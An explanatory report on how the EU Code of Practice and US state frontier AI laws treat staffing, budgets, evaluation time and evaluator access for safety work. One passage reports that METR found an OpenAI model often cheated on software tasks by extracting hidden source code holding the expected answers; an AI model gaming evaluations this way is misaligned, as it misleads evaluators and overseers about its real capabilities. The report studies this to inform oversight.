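# Resource and staffing provisions in frontier AI laws and codes of practice

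## What resource and staffing provisions are, and what effort reporting would require

Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have adopted rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The rules require these companies to look for ways a model could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and to reduce the danger. That work takes staff, money, time and computing power, and a company could assign three people to it or three hundred. Do the rules also specify how many people and how much money a company must commit, and would anyone outside the company find out how much it had committed?

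A resource provision requires a developer to commit people, money, time, information or computing power to risk management. A responsibility provision requires a named role, team or board committee to answer for managing risk. Effort reporting means that developers regularly disclose, in a common format, how much they put into safety work.

### The instruments and their legal force

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The Code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)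 Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026). Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. There are also international and voluntary commitments, and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, offers a comparison from another field.

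The EU and the US use different terms for similar things. The EU's Code covers systemic risk, which means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs the Code is called a Signatory. It sets out how it manages systemic risk in a Safety and Security Framework, and reports on a single model's risks, evaluations and safeguards in a Model Report. It sends both documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and may redact only what national security law protects.

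The US state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable, material risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Their heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a risk-management document called a frontier AI framework, and issue a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these laws and similar bills on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus may not protect the state laws, because in June 2026 two members of Congress put forward a discussion draft that would freeze state laws on how companies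 build AI systems for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The state laws are binding, so companies within their scope must comply whether or not they agree. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The Code is quasi-binding, meaning companies join voluntarily but joining has legal or practical consequences. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how, and the Code supplies a method. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, says signatories receive a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice*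 states more cautiously that following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not "conclusive evidence" of it, and this wording is the safer guide.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. By July 2025, Meta had announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. CSET expects the Code to matter even for companies that don't sign, because it indicates the depth and rigour that regulators may look for in any alternative.

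The legal force of a document does not determine how precise it is about resources, since a binding statute can omit them entirely and a voluntary pledge can include an exact number.

### Five kinds of provision

Legislators and drafters of codes can deal with resources in at least five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of provision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Naming who is responsible | "The developer shall appoint a senior executive who answers for severe risks." |
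| Requiring "adequate" resources | "The developer shall give its risk team adequate staff, funds and computing power." |
| Giving a benchmark input | "Evaluators shall have at least 15 working days to test a model before release." |
| Requiring a description in words | "The developer shall describe each year how it resources its risk team." |
| Requiring figures | "The developer shall state how many full-time staff its risk team had on 31 December." |

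Requiring a developer to name a responsible person gives the regulator someone to question, but it doesn't ensure that the person has any staff. A duty to provide "adequate" resources goes further, but the developer is the first to judge what is adequate. A regulator who disagrees has to show later, and with less information, that the developer was wrong.

Regulators have long had to choose between principles, such as "adequate" staff, and rules, such as 15 working days. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses this choice for frontier AI and gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle. Such a principle survives changes in technology because so little in it could go out of date. A numerical rule is much easier to enforce, since anyone can count the days. But the regulator has to know the right number beforehand, and a number that suits one model may be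 far too small for the next.

A duty to publish staffing figures does not require a developer to have enough staff, because the developer could comply by reporting zero. If a rule set a minimum but did not require reporting, a developer could meet it without anyone outside the company knowing. A written description can reveal a good deal about how a team works, but readers can rarely tell from two descriptions which company does more. Figures allow that comparison only if both companies count in the same way.

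### Why a legislature might regulate inputs

Counting staff is an indirect way to pursue safety. Legislators can often regulate the result instead, as when they cap a factory's emissions and let its owner find the cheapest way to meet the cap. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify regulation by the stage of a firm's activity it targets. Technology-based rules target the firm's actions by fixing the equipment or the steps, performance-based rules target the output, and management-based rules target planning by requiring the firm to analyse its own hazards and draw up procedures to control them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses much the same division for AI and calls detailed rules on behaviour and technology "prescriptive".

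Coglianese and Lazer favour performance standards where government can easily measure the output, and technology standards where the regulated firms are similar to one another and change little over time. They find the case for regulating management strongest where neither condition holds. Meat inspection is one of their examples. US inspectors who looked at and smelled carcasses had trouble detecting microbial contamination, and in 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry plants to find the points in their own process where they could control a hazard, set limits at those points and keep records.

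Frontier AI is hard to regulate through either outcomes or fixed design rules. Legislators are most concerned about catastrophes, and a year without one shows very little about whether a developer was careful or lucky. Regulators could require tests before release instead, but Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that uniform tests can work for general-purpose models, because people use them in so many ways. They would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes. They also doubt that fixed design rules would work, because the models differ technically and developers keep changing them.

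This argument supports regulating management, and extending it to resources takes a further step. Coglianese and Lazer provide most of that step in a simple model of a firm's decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*, knowing only the payoff *E(M)* it expects from implementing the plan. It then learns the actual payoff *M* and decides whether to implement. Without any penalty, the firm plans only if *E(M)* exceeds *C*, and implements only if *M* is above zero. The regulator can attach one expected penalty to failing to plan and another, *P*, to planning without implementing. A firm that faces *P* will implement at a loss if the loss is smaller than *P*.

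Sometimes requiring a firm to plan is enough to make it act, because the firm discovers savings that it had no reason to look for. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up reduction plans but not to carry them out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported that they had implemented at least some of the projects in their plans, though even a few projects would count and the facilities were describing their own conduct. Coglianese and Lazer think that, more commonly, planning and implementation both cost the firm more than they return, so the regulator has to enforce both.

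Thorough safety testing plausibly takes staff and computing power that a frontier developer could put into its next product, and it may delay a launch. Resource provisions address the risk that a developer writes an excellent safety plan but leaves the team that must carry it out short of people.

Resource figures are imperfect evidence of capacity. A large team can do poor work, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that what counts as good management is ambiguous. A single minimum for every company would also demand too much of some firms and too little of others, a weakness they find in uniform standards generally. A very low figure is more informative than a high one, because two people would struggle to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, while two hundred might cover them well or badly.

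### What an effort report must fix

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish two purposes of disclosure. One is to inform the public, in which case the information is itself the goal. The other is to change a firm's behaviour by making managers more aware of the harm they may cause, and Coglianese and Lazer regard disclosure rules with this aim as an elementary form of management-based regulation. Effort reporting could serve either purpose. In both cases, its designers have to decide who reports, which activities count, what unit to measure them in, what period the report covers, what form it takes and who receives it, and who checks it.

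If a developer announces that 200 of its people work on safety, that number is almost useless to a reader, even though it sounds precise.

A reporting rule has to name the legal entity that reports, because the 200 might work for an AI laboratory or for a parent company that also sells advertising and office software. It also has to set a threshold for inclusion. Under current definitions, few companies would be covered. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its systemic-risk duties. They also warned that the AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models.

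A reporting rule also needs to define which activities count. Staff who test a model for help with biological weapons would presumably be among the 200. Security engineers who protect the model from theft, moderators who remove abusive content, and researchers who study how models come to deceive their users may or may not be. Some work has two purposes. For example, an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also finishing a product. Unless the rule defines what counts and covers mixed roles, each company will choose its own definition, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count more people.

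The unit matters just as much, because different units can rank the same companies differently. "People" could mean everyone who spends any time on safety, or it could mean full-time equivalents, in which two half-time employees count as one. A report could instead use money, working days or hours of computing time. One developer may employ many researchers, while another may automate its tests and spend heavily on computation. Measuring safety work as a share of the company's total effort would produce a different ranking from measuring the absolute amount, and it also requires a figure for the total.

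A report also needs to specify the period it covers. Staff can be counted on a single day, but spending has to be added up over a period such as a year. If developers report whenever they release a model, the figures arrive at irregular intervals and cover periods of unequal length. Existing documents set different schedules. The European Commission text calls, with exceptions, for updated reports on a Signatory's most capable models at least every six months, whereas SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework.

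A report may be free text or a template with fixed fields, and it may go to a regulator, the public or both. The Code's separate transparency chapter already has a template, the Model Documentation Form, whose categories include energy and computing use, according to the Future of Life Institute. The recipient determines which purpose the report can serve. A confidential figure may help a regulator decide which company to question, but it does not expose the company to pressure from customers, investors or its own staff. The Massachusetts chemical plans had this limitation because the state treated them as proprietary and did not release them.

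Finally, someone has to check the report. The company's own management may sign it off, or a regulator or independent auditor may inspect the records behind it. Coglianese and Lazer describe several such arrangements. Massachusetts required a state-authorised planner to certify each chemical plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency experimented with private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check whether firms followed its accident-prevention rules. California's legislators left third-party audits out of SB 53, although a predecessor bill that Newsom vetoed had a section on them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. An auditor can only test a figure against a definition. Even with full access to the payroll, an auditor could not check a claim that 200 people work on safety until somebody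 had decided what "work on safety" means.

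## The EU Code of Practice: who must be responsible and what resources they must have

Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers who in a company must be responsible for systemic risk and what resources they must have. It sets out the responsibilities in detail but addresses resources only briefly.

### Legal standing

The Code's underlying duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the models secure. The article does not mention staff or budgets. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as a product safety law that relies heavily on operational rules written by European standards bodies. The European Commission's *Third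 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the Code might serve as a bridge until a standard for these models exists.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. It also brings a smaller benefit under Article 101 of the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine. In August 2025 the Commission's public list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

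The Commission's enforcement tools include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use these tools against both signatories and non-signatories. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These fines are for breaches of the Act, and breaching the Code does not automatically breach the Act. Understaffing alone would therefore be hard to punish. If a Signatory neglected Commitment 8, the Commission would probably have to show that this had led to a failure under Article 55, for instance because an understaffed team had never assessed a serious risk.

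### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's final text requires Signatories to define four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks and leading the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the people who manage the risks and checking their work. Assurance means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's measures are adequate.

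A Signatory must divide these responsibilities among five levels of the organisation, in a way that suits its structure: the board in its supervisory role, the top executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external assurance providers such as third-party auditors. The list includes both kinds of assurance provider only "if available", so it does not oblige a company to hire an outside auditor.

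Because a company could satisfy such general wording in many ways, the Code adds four conditions to make the outcome more predictable. A Signatory that meets all four, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Three of the conditions are lighter for small and medium enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up.

| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | Lighter version for small firms |
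|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body holds it | One board member may hold it |
| Ownership | Executives who run risk-creating work, such as research or product development, hold it and pass parts of it to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one top executive holds it, and that person does not also run risk-creating work | At least one top executive has the task |
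| Assurance | A suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, holds it, with support from an audit function and, as appropriate, outside assurance | The board periodically assesses the company's measures, for example by approving the Framework assessment |

This arrangement resembles the Three Lines model from corporate auditing, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cited. In that model, managers own the risks their work creates, a separate risk function monitors them, and internal audit checks both. Here, the head of research owns the risks, and that person has the strongest reason to press ahead but also decides what the company trains. A risk manager without that authority could do little more than object.

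### A worked example

Northmoor AI is an invented developer with 2,000 employees, too many to qualify for the lighter versions. The board's risk committee oversees systemic risk. The heads of research and product own the risks from their work and have delegated some of this responsibility to managers below them. A chief risk officer, who is one of the top executives and has no part in research or products, runs the risk assessments. The head of internal audit has a small staff, hires an outside firm when needed, and reports to the board on whether the whole process works. Northmoor meets all four conditions and can rely on the presumption.

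Then Northmoor's chief risk officer resigns, and the chief executive gives her duties to the head of product, who now both decides when to launch a model and runs the assessment that could delay the launch. Under the European Commission's text, the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce it. Northmoor loses the presumption for the whole of Measure 8.1, because a company has to meet every condition to keep it.

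Northmoor may still comply with Measure 8.1. The Measure's general wording requires clear responsibilities that suit the company's structure, and the ban on double roles appears only among the conditions for the presumption of compliance. Northmoor could therefore argue that its arrangement is clear and suitable, but it would struggle to persuade the AI Office because the drafters singled out this conflict of interest.

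If Northmoor had 40 employees, the result might be different. A small firm needs at least one top executive assigned to support and monitor risk management. The sentence on small firms does not repeat the ban on double roles, so a founder who leads research could arguably monitor the risks as well. The concession is understandable, although headcount is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

The large Northmoor could also qualify for the presumption with a chief risk officer who has no staff. The conditions mention only one supporting team, the internal audit function. Whether the risk officer gets staff depends on Measure 8.2.

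### What "appropriate" resources means

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies, meaning the board and the top executives, oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and will include human, financial and computational resources, as well as access to information and knowledge.

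The European Commission's glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is open-ended but sets the minimum required. A Signatory therefore has to provide all four kinds of resources, and a company that hired excellent evaluators but refused them computing power would fall short. The list does not include time. Even a large team may be unable to test a model properly with three days before a launch, although a company could argue that providing enough people also provides enough time.

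The Measure sets no amount or ratio, such as a share of research staff or computing power, and does not require a Signatory to record what it allocated. It also has no equivalent of the presumption in Measure 8.1, so there is no list of steps that would establish that a Signatory has complied. This gives the Signatory more freedom, but it also means the Signatory cannot point to a completed checklist if the AI Office thinks its team is too small.

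The resource requirement therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether a company has enough resources depends on the work the Code requires. Suppose Northmoor gives its new chief risk officer three analysts. The Code requires every Signatory to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must develop scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and continue monitoring after release. An official could conclude that three analysts cannot do this work without help from other teams. But if Northmoor had 40 analysts and a rival had 60, the official could not tell from the definition whether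 40 was enough.

Comparing companies might help, and the glossary allows it. "Appropriate" can refer to best practice, which the glossary defines as the processes and methods that providers of these models accept as best. But an official would need figures from Northmoor's competitors to compare its staffing with the industry norm, and Measure 8.2 does not require anyone to produce them.

The figures would also be hard to interpret. The heads of research and product are among those with responsibilities under Measure 8.1, because they manage the risks. Northmoor could count the computing power it gives to the head of research as a resource for someone with a systemic risk responsibility, even if nearly all of it went into training the next model. The Measure's purpose is a reason not to count it this way, and under a recital the whole chapter is to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing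 and mitigating systemic risk. But no rule in the Measure separates safety resources from the rest.

The regulator needs expertise to judge such cases. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the full team implementing the AI Act to 200. They gave no comparable staffing figure for the companies.

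### Incidents and staff independence

Commitment 9 of the Code, on serious incidents, also covers resources. Signatories commit to resourcing their processes for tracking and reporting incidents in a way that is "appropriate for the severity of the serious incident" and for the degree of their model's involvement. This standard is also vague, but the Code sets deadlines for initial reports. A Signatory has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

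A two-day deadline probably does more to ensure staffing than the word "appropriate", because a company with nobody on call is likely to miss it and the AI Office can easily see that it did. But the two days start only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a company with few people looking for incidents will tend to find out later.

Measure 8.3 requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of what would indicate one. Two examples are incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias. These conditions affect how useful risk staff are, since a larger team adds little if its members' bonuses depend on launching on time. Another example is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. A company could track the survey results from year to year, but the indicators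 are only examples, and a Signatory can demonstrate a healthy culture without running a survey.

### What a Signatory has to write down

Measure 8.2 has no recording duty of its own, but other parts of the chapter might supply one. Measure 1.1 requires a Safety and Security Framework to include a description of how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, "as specified in Commitment 8". It is debatable whether this extends to resources. Commitment 8 treats defining responsibilities and allocating resources as separate tasks, and the requirement in Measure 1.1 mentions only responsibility, so the plain wording would support a company that left resources out.

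But the same Measure also requires, more broadly, that the Framework give a high-level description of the company's current and planned processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk under the chapter. The European Commission's glossary includes governance steps under Commitments 7 to 10 among the mitigations. Allocating resources under Measure 8.2 is such a step, so the Framework ought to describe how the company does it.

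This is the better reading, but it requires little disclosure. Northmoor could write that its risk committee reviews the risk function's budget and staffing every year, which describes a process at a high level and gives no figures. If Northmoor did include figures, the AI Office would see them, because it receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of the Framework's approval. The public might not see them, because Measure 10.2 calls for a published summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it lets the company remove sensitive commercial information.

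Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework or its adherence to it has been seriously undermined. The company must assess whether the Framework's processes and measures are appropriate for its models' risks, now and over the next 12 months. It must also examine whether it has followed the Framework and explain any lapse.

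Resources could come up in both parts. If Northmoor expects to release a model with stronger biological capabilities next spring, an honest assessment would cover whether it has enough biologists. If Northmoor skipped an evaluation because the team was overstretched, it would have to give that as the reason and, if the problem might recur, plan a remedy. But Measure 1.3 does not mention resources, and a company could complete the assessment without reviewing its staffing. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office its Framework and any updates, but does not list the assessment.

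Measure 10.1 is the most useful provision for an outside investigator. It requires Signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the chapter. The glossary counts governance as part of mitigation, so a board decision to double or halve the risk team's budget should count as a key decision. A company that kept no record of such a decision would struggle to show that its management had overseen the allocation.

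Even so, Northmoor would have to hand over a record of decisions, not a staffing report. Measure 10.1 lets a Signatory keep the information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. It prescribes no unit, so Northmoor's minutes might record a budget in euros while a rival's recorded job openings. Gradual changes could also go unrecorded. If six people left the risk team over a year and managers did not replace them, there may have been no key decision to track. The Measure separately lists documents that a company must draw up and keep current, but these cover the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, not staffing or budgets.

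### How the drafts treated resources

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code. In each, the commitment on responsibility referred to resources but gave no staffing figure or other amount. By the final version, the drafters had removed a set of qualitative indicators.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, was the least detailed version. Signatories would "allocate responsibility and resources" for systemic risk at executive and board level, for instance by setting up a risk committee. The drafters planned to add key performance indicators (KPIs) as evidence of compliance, and said they had left them out for lack of time. They also asked whether the requirements should vary with a provider's size. The final Measure 8.1 settles this question by including lighter versions.

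The indicators first appeared in the December draft. One called for larger companies to have a chief risk officer with a "sufficiently well-staffed risk function" and for small ones to have a named executive with "sufficient staffing, time, and support", so the draft still listed time as a resource. Another called for the board members who oversee risk to have adequate resources and access to at least everything the company documented for the authorities. The draft labelled all of these as potential indicators and invited comments on them.

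The December draft's indicators for responsibility and resources were imprecise. An official would have found "sufficiently well-staffed" about as hard to apply as the final text's "appropriate". Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission proposed indicators that anyone could measure, such as the percentage of copies of unreleased model weights under the required security protections, with a target of 100%, or access for outside assessors within 30 days of a request. The final text is more specific in one respect, because it lists money and computing power as separate kinds of resource, which the December commitment on responsibility did not.

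The greater loss was a link between resources and self-assessment. One indicator in the December draft was met only if the company's own assessment concluded that it had allocated appropriate levels of responsibility and resources across the organisation. Companies were to carry out this assessment at least every six months and consider whether the "policies, resources, and mitigations" in the Framework were still proportional to the risks. Under the final Code, the assessment is yearly by default and covers "processes and measures". A company could still have judged itself favourably under the December draft, but it would have had to consider resources explicitly and support its conclusion with evidence.

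In March 2025 the drafters removed key performance indicators (KPIs) from the whole Code and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version. The AI Act allowed this, because Article 56 calls for such indicators only "as appropriate". In the European Commission's third draft, the commitment on responsibility already had the three parts of the final Commitment 8: responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

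The published drafts do not show who asked for the change. The drafters had received 336 responses to the December draft and had held workshops with providers. In their opening statement to the third draft, they refer to streamlining and simplifying the text but name no company or group that wanted the KPIs removed. The December draft does record that providers objected to strict mandates for external assessment, and that the new indicators on responsibility were a response to stakeholders' suggestions for robust oversight. Companies had an obvious interest in a lighter text, but that is not evidence that they secured this deletion.

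The drafters said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The March draft committed companies to notifying the AI Office regularly of how they were implementing the Code and to offering clarifications, including through interviews. Those regular reports could have included information about resources. The final chapter has ten commitments, but no separate one for this kind of reporting. Its main reporting duty is the Model Report, which focuses on particular models and covers resources only for the teams that evaluate them.

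## The EU Code of Practice: staffing, time and compute for model evaluations

The Code's most detailed resource provisions cover model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An evaluator might ask a model expert-level questions about viruses, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. Companies rely on these tests when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and testers who lack time or access may miss a dangerous ability.

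Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter sets the standards for these tests. It applies to the full risk assessment that a Signatory must complete before placing a model on the market, not to the lighter checks the Signatory runs during development.

### What an evaluation team must have

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The European Commission text lists three alternative qualifications that would indicate such expertise:

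- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent study or transferable experience

These qualifications are only indicative, so a Signatory could show expertise in another way. The appendix also doesn't specify how many team members should have them.

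The team must then receive several kinds of resources.

| Resource | What the appendix calls for |
|---|---|
| Model access | Adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | The model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
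| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results competently |
| Computing power | An adequate budget, including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Staffing | "Adequate staffing", with no further detail |
| Engineering | Adequate budgets and support, including for inspecting results for bugs and refusals |

Evaluators need a version of the model with few safeguards because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a biology test even if it could answer the questions. They need engineers because a software fault can also look like a lack of ability.

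Evaluations can also overestimate a model's capabilities. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but a team without the staff to inspect the model's work could have reported the higher one in good faith.

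### The 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 includes time, which Commitment 8's general list of resources does not. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls this a requirement, but the Code presents it as an example, not a fixed minimum.

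The Code requires enough time for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. A Signatory that repeats an established test on a slightly changed model might be able to justify allowing a week, while one that has to invent a test for an unfamiliar risk might need more than 20 days. The 20 days are only an example, but a company that allowed five would have to explain why its case was unusual. The appendix leaves open whether a team that covers several risks should get 20 days for each or for all of them together.

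Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. They also say that longer testing requires the developer to assign staff to oversee it, may delay the release, and may produce results that no longer apply to the released version because the model has changed so much in the meantime. Sending evaluators a newer version partway through helps with the last problem but leaves less time to test each version.

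### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires a Signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own team. A Signatory is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

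Outside evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and other resources, as Appendix 3.4 describes. The developer may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. This spares the developer from inspecting another organisation's workforce, but an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has little incentive to say its team is too small.

"Adequate" access is just as open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the internals. They match these levels, in order, to three terms in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

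The AI Office does not have to follow this scheme, but adopting it would raise expectations considerably. A recital in the Code states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which under the scheme means grey-box access. The main objection is that evaluators who can see more of a model could leak or reconstruct more of the developer's technology. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this security risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can access.

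### What the Model Report must describe

Measure 7.3, point (1)(g), requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that the Signatory gave to its internal evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. This is the chapter's clearest duty to report on resources. The AI Office receives the description for each model that needs a Model Report, without having to ask. The Signatory can instead have outside evaluators send their information directly to the AI Office.

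Signatories should normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A Signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one first. The interim report must explain why the Signatory considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe evaluation resources. That description could therefore arrive three weeks after the release. Small and mid-sized companies may also give less detail.

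The public may never see the description. As with the Framework, Measure 10.2 calls for a public summary only where necessary, and the company may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not mention evaluation resources.

Measure 7.3 also sets no format or unit for resources, so a Signatory could describe its team in headcount, working days, money or general terms. The measure does use numbers elsewhere; for example, it requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

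Commitment 9 requires "appropriate" resourcing for handling serious incidents, but the company does not have to describe the staff who do this work, because point (1)(g) does not cover them. After its initial report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

### Two developers with "adequate staffing"

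Two hypothetical developers, Halden and Corvane, each have a new model that needs a full assessment for the four risks the Code names. Each writes in its Model Report that its internal evaluators had "adequate staffing" for 20 business days. Halden had 12 full-time evaluators, or 240 person-days of work, while Corvane had 40, or 800 person-days.

An official reading these reports would learn that both companies allowed the period the Code gives as an example and consider their teams large enough, but not that Corvane put in more than three times as much work. If each company divided its team evenly among the four risks, Halden had three people and 60 person-days for each risk, while Corvane had ten people and 200 person-days. Three people might be enough to run an established set of biology questions, but they would find it much harder to design a new test for loss of control, run it and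 interpret the results within four weeks.

The official could fairly object that "adequate staffing" merely repeats the legal standard, when Measure 7.3 asks for a description. But Halden could then reply that it had "a multidisciplinary team of biologists, security specialists and engineers", which is a description but still contains no number.

Person-days would improve the comparison but not settle it. Suppose Halden's model was similarly safe to an earlier one for two of the four risks. Its 12 evaluators could then spend 120 person-days on each of the other two. If Corvane's 40 evaluators spent only half their time on testing, its total would fall to 400. Halden might also have automated more of its tests and spent more on computing power. An official would therefore need to know the number of people and days, which risks the team covered, the share of their time people spent on those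 risks, and how much computing power they used.

Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer testing period always means more expert hours. This is reasonable when comparing a short and a long test by the same team. It does not hold for Halden and Corvane, whose staffing differs even though they report the same number of days.

A voluntary standard could supply some of the missing structure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. METR staff contributed to STREAM, which at the time focused on chemical and biological weapons.

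### The time and access evaluators have received

Public evidence on evaluation time comes mainly from evaluators' own reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the periods that these sources disclosed up to April 2026. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors. The table gives a selection. UK AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biosecurity.

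| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
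| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's example. METR received access four weeks (about 20 business days) before release, though its evaluation took only three weeks. The Code's underlying duties took effect five days before the release. Every later model in the table has a shorter reported period, and both developers had signed the Code.

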